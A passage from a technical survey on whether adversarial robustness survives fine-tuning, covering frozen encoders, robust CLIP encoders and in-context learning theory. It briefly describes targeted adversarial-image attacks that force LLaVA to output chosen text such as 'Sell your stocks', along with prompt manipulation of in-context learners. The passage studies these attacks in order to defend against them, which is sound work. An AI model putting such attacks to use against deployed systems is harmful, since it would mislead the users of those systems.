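At λ = 0.005, robust accuracy was half the 17.61% originally reported, but clean accuracy was 5.5 points higher. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy hardly changed. At about 82% clean accuracy, robust accuracy was 15.42% in the original experiment and 16.67% in the re-test. The published results therefore hold under 100 steps of PGD, but a developer cannot expect a value of λ to give the same accuracies in a different training set-up.

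In the re-test, plain fine-tuning of eight blocks did better on both measures than every setting of the penalty. Freezing the early layers was apparently more effective than training every layer with a penalty on the final features.

CARTL also had an advantage on other pairs of datasets, with six blocks retrained and λ = 0.1 for the older penalty. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

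| Transfer | Feature penalty, all weights | Plain fine-tuning | CARTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 85.90%, 6.67% | 92.83%, 17.64% | 93.96%, 22.21% |
| CIFAR-100 to GTSRB | 70.34%, 15.85% | 80.40%, 30.25% | 83.07%, 47.34% |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 94.32%, 4.68% | 94.86%, 11.52% | 94.76%, 21.65% |
| GTSRB to SVHN | 81.80%, 1.08% | 93.91%, 6.08% | 94.07%, 15.26% |

CARTL also requires whoever pre-trains the network to know in advance how many blocks later users will retrain, because the first penalty acts on one particular layer. A developer who downloads an existing robust network can use only the second change.

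### Batch normalisation changes a frozen encoder

An encoder can change even when its weights are frozen. Batch normalisation layers keep running averages of the mean and spread of their inputs, and common software still updates these averages during training. The layers also have a scale and a shift, which training adjusts like other weights.

Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the two separately. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

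| Transfer | Averages update | Encoder's averages frozen | Scale and shift in the retrained blocks also frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, 8 blocks | 91.17%, 14.36% | 90.86%, 14.89% | 90.84%, 18.54% |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN, 6 blocks | 95.29%, 3.88% | 95.24%, 9.22% | 94.86%, 11.52% |
| CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, 6 blocks | 93.02%, 30.22% | 89.29%, 32.22% | 88.94%, 34.53% |

On SVHN, freezing the averages more than doubled robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On traffic signs, it raised robust accuracy by 2 points but lowered clean accuracy by nearly 4. The plain fine-tuning results in the earlier comparisons closely match the last column, so they already include the benefit of freezing. A developer who fine-tunes the last blocks with default settings should expect lower robust accuracy than those results show.

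### Larger transformers

All these networks are convolutional, and most are small by current standards. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned adversarially pre-trained ViT-B and Swin-B transformers on clean images, using six methods that ranged from full fine-tuning to training a new linear head. They tested on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 with 10-step PGD at 8/255.

Every method preserved some robustness, but the amount varied greatly. On Caltech256, training only a linear head on a frozen encoder gave at least 20% higher robust accuracy than any other method, with similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it had lower clean accuracy and no clear advantage in robustness. Hua and colleagues suggest that the frozen features suited Caltech256 well enough but could not adapt to CIFAR-10.

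Comparing ordinary with adversarial fine-tuning shows how much of each model's robustness came from pre-training. On Caltech256, adversarial fine-tuning accounted for 99% of the final robustness of the fully fine-tuned Swin-B, so ordinary full fine-tuning had preserved about 1% of the robustness the model could reach. For the linear head, 87% of the final robustness came from pre-training.

Training only a few weights did not guarantee that most of a model's robustness came from pre-training. Visual prompt tuning freezes the original network and adds a small number of trainable inputs to each layer, yet only 22% of its final robustness came from pre-training. The added inputs can change the features even though the original weights stay fixed.

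Ten-step PGD is a relatively weak attack, and a stronger one might lower these figures. Later work on robust transformers does not necessarily show how much robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning. For example, *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) starts from a robust Swin-B but fine-tunes it on adversarial examples, so its results combine robustness inherited from pre-training with robustness gained during fine-tuning.

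### Better clean accuracy is a different result

Two papers from 2020 report that adversarially trained networks "transfer better". In both, the phrase refers to higher accuracy on clean images, although the titles seem to suggest that fine-tuned networks inherit robustness.

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned ordinary and robust ImageNet networks on 12 datasets, with the best architecture and training budget chosen for each dataset. The table gives clean accuracy for some of the datasets and the average over all 12.

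| Dataset | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Full fine-tuning, ordinary | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Average of 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

The result is surprising because the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself. Salman and colleagues argue that robustness and ImageNet accuracy separately help transfer. Among networks with the same training budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on the new tasks.

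None of these figures measures robust accuracy. The researchers contrast their interest in downstream accuracy with Shafahi and colleagues' interest in downstream robustness. A fully fine-tuned model with 98.70% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 may well have almost no resistance to attack, as the 0.61% from Shafahi and colleagues suggests.

Some of the best starting points for fine-tuning were barely robust even before it. The networks were adversarially trained on image changes whose ℓ2 size was capped at a set budget, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, an ℓ2 change of 3 alters each pixel value by about 2/255, and a change of 0.1 alters it by less than a tenth of 1/255.

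Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached a similar conclusion from 14,400 fine-tuned models. They started from one ordinary and three robust ResNet-50 networks, retrained the head and between zero and nine blocks, and used as few as 100 training images. The robust networks reached higher test accuracy on all six target datasets, especially with little data, and did so in fewer passes through the images. Fine-tuning one or three blocks worked best. They used no adversarial examples in fine-tuning and measured accuracy on clean test images.

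Both papers' results on clean accuracy conflict with those of Shafahi and colleagues, whose earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 gave 90.49% with the ordinary ImageNet encoder and 88.33% with the adversarially trained one. Utrera and colleagues suggest that the type of budget explains the difference. Shafahi and colleagues limited the change to each pixel, whereas Utrera and colleagues trained their best network against an ℓ2 budget of 3.

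That cannot be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues also tried per-pixel budgets, and a frozen ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 reached 93.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.16% for an ordinary one. The two groups' robust encoders differ by 5 points, and their ordinary encoders, with the same architecture, differ by 12. The groups therefore disagree mostly about how well an ordinary frozen encoder performs, which may depend on how each prepared the images and trained the head.

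### Image corruptions are a different test

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, measured how models cope with 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and changes of contrast. They state in a heading that adversarially trained networks do not transfer robustness, but they never attacked their models, so this result does not directly answer the question of this section.

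Their main measure is the share of performance that a model loses on average:

$$1 - \frac{\tfrac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} P_c}{P_{clean}}$$

P_c is performance under corruption c. The corruptions are the same for every model, whereas an attacker looks for the change that most harms one model's performance on one image. A network can therefore perform well on images with snow or blur and still fail under an attack of size 1/255.

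For their main experiments, Yamada and Otani used two networks trained on artificially corrupted images instead of adversarial examples. These networks kept much of their advantage when the encoder was frozen. In object detection, noise lowered the score by 36% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 16% for the better of the two networks. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, however, the ordinary network was the most robust to the corruptions.

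Yamada and Otani fully fine-tuned four of the networks released by Salman and colleagues, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, to detect objects and to label every pixel of an image. The network with the smallest budget was the most robust to corruptions on ImageNet, but after fine-tuning it lost the largest share of its performance on both tasks.

Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pre-training does not help robustness transfer. But among these four networks, those with larger budgets lost a smaller share of their performance to corruptions, although they also performed worse on clean images. The order of the networks changed between ImageNet and the new tasks, but this only weakly supports the heading, even for corruptions.

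## Keeping the robust weights fixed

Shafahi and colleagues found that a model with a frozen robust encoder and a new head inherits some robustness. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on how much an attack can raise such a model's loss.

### A bound from the encoder and the head

The head is linear, so the model is f(x) = W g(x), where g is the encoder and W has one row of weights, Wᵢ, for each class. The bound takes three steps:

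1. The cross-entropy loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any class score. In the worst case, the correct class loses that amount and the wrong classes gain it.
2. The score of class i changes by Wᵢ · (g(x+δ) − g(x)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the length of Wᵢ times the distance that the features move.
3. Taking the worst allowed change for each image and averaging over n images gives the bound.

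$$L_{adv} - L \;\le\; 2\,\max_i \|W_i\|_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\big\|g(x_j+\delta)-g(x_j)\big\|_2$$

Nern and colleagues call the average on the right the adversarial sensitivity score. It needs no labels, so a developer can estimate it before training a head.

In one test, the encoder was a Wide ResNet adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, the new task was CIFAR-10, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. The features moved by 0.98 on average, and the longest row of the head had length 4.4. The bound on the extra loss is therefore 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 ≈ 8.6, while the measured increase was 0.74.

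A bound of 8.6 is too large to guarantee any accuracy. If the model misclassifies an image, the correct label has at most half the probability, so the loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The error rate under attack is therefore at most the average loss under attack divided by 0.69. Here the clean loss was 0.82, so the bound allows a loss of 9.4 and an error rate of about 1,360%. The bound limits the error rate only if the clean loss and the bound add up to less than 0.69. An encoder whose features moved by only 0.05, with rows no longer than 1 and a clean loss of 0.25, would have an error rate under attack of at most about 50%.

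None of the six combinations in the paper came close. The bounds below are products of the paper's rounded figures. Intel Image is a dataset of photos showing six kinds of scene.

| Pre-training data, budget | New task | Sensitivity score | Bound on extra loss | Measured extra loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 8.6 | 0.74 | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 19.4 | 0.80 | 56.2% |
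| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 6.5 | 0.47 | 56.8% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 59.7 | 4.14 | 16% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 212.8 | 9.40 | 0% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 2.75 | 7.7 | 0.14 | 85.3% |

The bound was 12 to 55 times the measured increase in loss. For each encoder, it ranked the three tasks correctly by that increase, though three tasks is a small sample. It did not rank them correctly by robust accuracy. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, Fashion-MNIST had the largest bound but higher robust accuracy than CIFAR-10. The figures are estimates, because the researchers used PGD to find how far the features could move.

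The sensitivity score works better as a warning. The ImageNet encoder scored 1.27 on its own pre-training data. It scored 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, with the images enlarged to ImageNet size, and robustness collapsed on both datasets. The enlargement caused part of the problem. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels a side instead of 256 raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57% and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 86%. The score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, so it would not have predicted such a large improvement.

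The bound also suggests keeping the head's weights small. A penalty on the weights cut the longest row for CIFAR-10 from 4.4 to 2.1 and the extra loss from 0.74 to 0.46. But halving every weight in a linear head halves the bound without changing any predictions. The paper gives no robust accuracy for the penalised heads, so they may not have been any more robust.

### A test for single images

A second theorem avoids this problem by comparing the movement of the features with the model's lead on one image. If the model classifies x correctly as y, no allowed change can alter the answer as long as

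$$\max_{\delta\in S}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j\ne y}\ \frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}$$

The right side is the distance the features can move before another class's score could match the top score. Scaling the head does not change this distance.

In the earlier two-feature example, an attack moved an image's features from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), a distance of 1.58. The head with a weight difference of (1, −1) had a lead of 1 and could tolerate a movement of 0.71, and the attack fooled it. The head with a difference of (0.2, 1) could tolerate 1.37, which is also less than 1.58, so the theorem gives no guarantee, yet its lead grew. The theorem assumes the features move in the worst direction for the head, which they often do not.

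In the experiments, every image that met the condition withstood PGD, but many robust images did not meet it. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, the condition held for 13.4% of CIFAR-10 images (an appendix gives 11.3% for the same test), while robust accuracy was 42.2%. The best case was the ImageNet encoder on Intel Image at 1/255, where the condition held for 56.2% of images and robust accuracy was 85.3%.

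### When freezing preserves less

A frozen encoder is not always more robust. Nern and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on clean images and with a two-stage method that trains the head first and then all the weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Pre-training data, budget | New task | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning | Head first, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
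| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9%, 42.2% | 94.2%, 3.9% | 93.9%, 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84%, 56.2% | 95.1%, 40% | 95%, 36% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4%, 15.8% | 98.6%, 38.4% | 98.5%, 44.5% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2%, 0% | 95.7%, 63.5% | 95.6%, 73.9% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2%, 85.3% | 93.9%, 85.8% | 93.9%, 85.9% |

With the CIFAR-100 encoder, freezing preserved the most robustness, as in most earlier experiments, but with the ImageNet encoder it preserved the least. The ImageNet encoder's features were already very sensitive on enlarged images, and fine-tuning made them less so. On Fashion-MNIST, the sensitivity score fell from 53.2 to 9.0 with full fine-tuning and to 5.1 with the two-stage method. However, the ImageNet tests used a perturbation budget of only 1/255, and the fine-tuned models' robustness might have been close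 to zero at 8/255.

### A condition for inheriting robustness

The bound takes the encoder's sensitivity as given. In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of why adversarial training reduces that sensitivity, and prove that, under a certain condition, a head trained on clean data inherits the encoder's robustness.

In their model, an image is z = Mx + noise. The list x contains d underlying features, of which only about k are present in any one image, and M is a fixed rotation that mixes them into pixels. The encoder has one hidden layer, and each node switches on only when its input passes a threshold, which screens out the noise.

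An attacker can exploit only the nodes that are on. If each node responds to a single feature, those are the nodes for the k features present. If a node mixes several features, any one of them switches it on and exposes its weights for the absent ones too. When all the features matter about equally, the harm from an attack of size ε grows with ε√k without mixing and can approach ε√d with it, where d is the total number of features. The paper's simulation uses d = 1,000 and k = 10, so mixing could make an attack up to √(1,000/10) = 10 times as harmful.

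Xing and colleagues prove that if the encoder minimises the adversarial pre-training loss and every hidden node carries exactly one feature, an attack raises the downstream loss by an amount of order ε√k, even though the head was trained only on clean data. They also prove that some encoders with the lowest possible clean loss are much more vulnerable, but not that ordinary training must produce one.

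The condition is demanding because the new task must mix its features into pixels in the same way as the old one, with few features present in each image. The main proof covers small attacks measured by the ℓ2 norm. The inheritance result also assumes that every node ends up with a single feature, but the result on supervised pre-training shows this only for almost all nodes.

In their experiments with a ResNet-18, robustness depended heavily on how closely the new task resembled the old one. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 had 49.5% robust accuracy at 8/255, and 42.9% when given a new head trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. After pre-training on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 10.8%, or 18.5% with contrastive pre-training, which uses no labels and teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same photo. With Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet,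 the figures were 13.1% and 15.0%.

Nern and colleagues measured a far higher 42.2% for the same transfer from CIFAR-100. Their encoder was larger and was trained differently. Their PGD attack also used a step size of 0.7 times the budget, chosen because it moved the features furthest. An attack tuned against the classifier might have lowered the figure.

### Robust CLIP encoders

With CLIP, a user can apply a frozen image encoder to a new task without training a head. CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which learned from 400 million captioned images to place matching pictures and texts close together. To classify an image, the user writes a text tₖ for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class with the highest score:

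$$f_k(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

This is called zero-shot classification, because the model uses no labelled images from the task. The text vectors serve as the head. The original CLIP has no resistance to attack, so someone must first make φ robust, but they only need to do it once.

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. Their method, TeCoA, fine-tunes the image encoder on adversarial versions of labelled ImageNet photos and leaves the text encoder alone:

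$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{f_{y_i}(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}$$

According to *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), the original setting was two-step PGD with a budget of 1/255.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses. TeCoA compares images only with the names of ImageNet's classes, so it may distort the features that other tasks need. And the cosine ignores the length of the feature vector, which can therefore change freely during fine-tuning, although vision-language models built on CLIP use the length too. Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or texts. It keeps the features of an attacked image close to the original encoder's features for the clean image:

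$$L_{FARE}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{org}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The attacked image z may equal x, so a small loss also means that fine-tuning has barely changed the features of clean images. By the triangle inequality, an attack can then move the new features by at most 2√L_FARE. FARE therefore reduces the sensitivity score of Nern and colleagues almost directly, at least on images like those in training. In contrast, the feature penalty of Shafahi and colleagues compared the two encoders only on clean images.

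Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder for two passes through ImageNet with ten-step PGD, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They trained their own versions of TeCoA in the same way and tested all the models on 13 other datasets with the first two attacks in AutoAttack. The table gives average accuracy.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
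|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The robustness carried over to datasets not used in the fine-tuning. FARE kept about 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training budget, but it was not always more robust. With the smaller budget, TeCoA was 6.5 points better under the stronger attack.

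The averages combine very different tasks. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 74.4% on STL-10 and 2.6% on aircraft models. On PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, accuracy was within 0.2 points of 50.2% with or without an attack, about what guessing would achieve. Excluding PCAM from the average almost eliminates FARE's 0.5-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255. Fine-tuning also seriously reduced clean accuracy on some tasks, such as classifying satellite photos, where it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

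### Replacing the encoder in a vision-language model

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo answer questions about pictures by passing features from a frozen CLIP encoder to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in both models without retraining anything else. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

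| Encoder, training budget | Captions, clean | Captions, attack at 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE's clean scores are closer to the original model's, which is the aim of its objective. An attack still cut the caption score of the most robust version by 60%.

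The encoders did much better against attackers who wanted one particular output. The researchers chose six target texts, including "Sell your stocks", and tried to make LLaVA produce each of them on 25 images, with 10,000 attack steps per image. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder at both 2/255 and 4/255, while none succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255. The claim in the paper's abstract that such attacks are "no longer possible" is too strong, because zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and a different attack might do better.

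The FARE encoders also protected LLaVA against attacks transferred from OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP. The adversarial images that the researchers computed on that model lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, but LLaVA scored above 100 on the same images with the FARE encoders. The researchers did not test images computed on a model with a robust encoder. An attacker would naturally use such a model, since the robust weights are public and Awad and colleagues found that attacks from adversarially trained networks can transfer better.

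Even without an attack, replacing LLaVA's original encoder with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's score from 84.5 to 76.3 on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. The encoder's weights are also no longer fixed if a developer later fine-tunes it together with the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after that training.

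Later work has mostly shifted the balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 23.84% higher robust accuracy than FARE and 3.41% lower clean accuracy. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* tests its method with 100-step PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, but trains with perturbations of only 1/255 or 2/255. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) instead applies its defence at inference time, with a "counterattack" on the incoming image. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs protection too, and trains it with a loss similar to FARE's and TeCoA's.

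### Learning a new task from examples in the input

A transformer can also adapt through in-context learning, which keeps all the weights fixed and needs no new head or new class names. The user puts labelled examples of the task in the model's input, followed by an unlabelled query, and the model infers the task from the examples. If adversarial pre-training made this process robust, clean examples would be enough to make the model a robust classifier for a new task.

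In *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) proved a first result of this kind for a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Their tasks have two classes and two main kinds of feature, strong ones of size α and weak ones of size β. A small attack can reverse only the weak features. The attacker changes only the query.

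Their proof shows that ordinary pre-training produces a model that adds up all the features equally, while adversarial pre-training produces one that weights each feature roughly by its strength in the examples. A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose there is one strong feature of size 20 and n weak ones of size 1, and the attacker can lower each by 2. The remaining lead of the correct class is

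$$\text{equal weights: } (20+n) - 2(1+n) = 18-n$$

$$\text{weights by strength: } (20^2+n) - 2(20+n) = 360-n$$

The ordinary model fails with more than 18 weak features, and the adversarially trained model with more than 360. In general, the tolerable number of weak features per strong feature grows with α/β for the ordinary model and with (α/β)² for the adversarially trained one. But if the training budget is too large, the best weights are all zero and the model makes no prediction.

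The gain on real images was uneven. The researchers tested every pair of classes in three datasets, with budgets of 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% on MNIST and from 20% to 62% on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 21% to 34% on CIFAR-10, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

The theorem also concerns the average lead, not accuracy. A model with a lead of 10 on half the images and −1 on the other half has an average lead of 4.5 but classifies only half of them correctly.

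### Optimal robustness for Gaussian mixtures

In October 2026, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved a stronger result, which covers accuracy directly and transformers with many layers. Each input has the form

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim N(\mu, \Sigma)$$

where y is the label, +1 or −1. The vector a follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which are the same for every task. The rotation U is random and differs between tasks, so the model must work out from the examples which directions matter. The attacker may move the query by a limited ℓ2 distance, shorter than μ.

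For each task there is a lowest possible error under attack, the robust Bayes error, which even a classifier with full knowledge of the task cannot beat. A linear classifier reaches it. Before rotation, its weights are

$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attack budget. If the features are independent, feature i gets the weight μᵢ / (Σᵢᵢ + τ).

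Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 10, because the second feature is weak but very consistent. With τ = 1, which corresponds to an attack of length 0.51, the best weights are 0.50 and 0.10. The weights chosen without an attacker give 92% accuracy on clean inputs and 1% under that attack, while the weights for τ = 1 give 85% and 69%.

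The transformer can build these weights from the examples. Multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results gives the rotated mean Uμ. Each further layer can multiply by the examples' second-moment matrix, so L layers can combine μ, Σμ and so on up to Σᴸ⁻¹μ. The optimal weights are such a combination if L is at least r, the number of distinct variances among the directions in which μ has a component. In the two-feature case r is 2, so two layers are enough.

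Kumano proves that adversarial training finds suitable weights. With T pre-training tasks and N examples per task,

$$\text{robust error} - \text{robust Bayes error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

with high probability, for every rotation, including ones that never occurred in training. The gap closes only if both T and N grow. The formula hides constants that depend on the dimension and the data, so it does not say how many tasks or examples are enough. Ordinary training leaves a fixed gap when r is at least 2, however much data there is. A larger or more broadly trained model of this kind would therefore not become optimally robust without adversarial training.

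Robustness lowers clean accuracy and requires more examples. To come within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, ordinary prediction needs one example, while robust prediction needs a number that grows with the square root of the dimension.

Unlike the 2025 result, this one allows features of any strength and models with any number of layers, and its guarantee is about errors. But the main theorem assumes that training finds the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not do. Kumano proves convergence only for two layers and r of at most 2, when only one weight matrix is trained.

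The experiments go beyond the theory. They test six-layer transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in ordinary language models, on pairs of image classes absent from pre-training. Each input contains 50 examples per class.

| Dataset | Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
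| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

The 52.8% on Tiny ImageNet is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The transformers also received each image as a compressed list of 512 numbers, and the attacker changed those numbers instead of the pixels. The new classes came from the same dataset as the old ones, so the test did not include the change of image type that made the frozen ImageNet encoder fail on CIFAR-10.

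Deployed models violate most of the theory's assumptions. The theory uses linear attention, which omits the softmax and the other nonlinear layers. This makes the model's answer a linear function of the query and the worst attack easy to calculate. The theory also assumes that tasks are rotations of one another with a common mean and covariance, which is not true of real tasks. Both papers assume clean examples, but an attacker may be able to change the prompt itself. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* found that such an attacker could force a chosen output from both linear transformers and transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. Adversarial training during pre-training or fine-tuning made this much harder.

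## Adversarial training during fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning, even with a frozen robust encoder, usually leaves a model much less robust on the new task than adversarial training on that task would. The direct remedy is to make the fine-tuning adversarial. When Chen and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was about 50% after either ordinary or adversarial pre-training, so the type of pre-training seemed to matter little. It matters a great deal on harder tasks, although ordinarily pre-trained networks do worse partly because of how developers fine-tune them.

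### Early experiments on CIFAR

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) responds to a claim that pre-training saves time but does not improve the final model. Hendrycks et al. adversarially trained a Wide ResNet on ImageNet photos shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR for only five epochs (passes through the training data). The table gives results under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

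| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from random weights | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Adversarially training only the last layer gave robust accuracies of 46.6% and 26.1%, slightly better than training a whole network from scratch. A smaller network lost only about one point of robust accuracy when 153 ImageNet classes resembling those of CIFAR-10 were removed, so the gain did not depend on such classes.

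The pre-trained network had been trained on many more images and on attacks against them, so the comparison does not separate these two advantages. The short fine-tuning may also have helped by limiting overfitting. The network trained from scratch overfitted badly, classifying 100% of its attacked training images correctly but only 45.8% of the attacked test images. Hendrycks and colleagues also report that pre-training without attacks, or with attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class, did not provide substantial robustness. Five epochs at a low learning rate may be too few for a network pre-trained without attacks to become robust.

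Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, transferred a 56-layer ResNet from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. They separately varied the training used in pre-training and in fine-tuning, and also varied the number of layers they retrained. The table gives accuracy under white-box PGD at 8/256.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Last layer | Last 18 layers | All layers |
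|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Ordinary | 12.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | PGD | 0.0% | 1.0% | 39.2% |
| PGD | PGD | 20.3% | 39.1% | 41.3% |

PGD training from scratch gave 36.1% robust accuracy. The paper emphasizes the 5.2-point gain from using PGD in both pre-training and fine-tuning, but ordinary pre-training followed by PGD fine-tuning already gained 3.1 points. The starting network mattered much more when part of it stayed frozen. When only the last 18 layers were retrained, robust accuracy was 39.1% with robust pre-training and 1.0% with ordinary pre-training.

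Both papers used plentiful CIFAR data. With very few images per class, Shafahi and colleagues got better results by freezing a robust encoder and training the head on clean images.

### Why small updates fail from an ordinary network

Hua and colleagues found the same dependence on the starting network in large transformers. They fine-tuned with seven-step PGD at 8/255, and their robust networks came from adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255. These are the results for ViT-B under 10-step PGD at 8/255:

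| Weights updated | CIFAR-10, ordinary start | CIFAR-10, robust start | Caltech256, ordinary start | Caltech256, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.45% | 51.62% | 25.91% | 36.68% |
| LoRA matrices and head | 47.68% | 56.28% | 1.07% | 45.16% |
| Added inputs (visual prompt tuning) and head | 31.40% | 54.25% | 9.89% | 46.79% |
| Biases and head | 31.19% | 52.94% | 16.07% | 47.19% |
| Adapters and head | 29.13% | 52.63% | 10.94% | 46.51% |
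| Head only | 0.21% | 35.81% | 0.50% | 48.22% |

With full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the choice between an ordinary and a robust pre-trained model made a difference of about one point for this network (seven for Swin-B). With the other methods, the difference was usually more than 20 points. Full fine-tuning was the best method when starting from an ordinary model, but on Caltech256 it was the worst when starting from a robust one.

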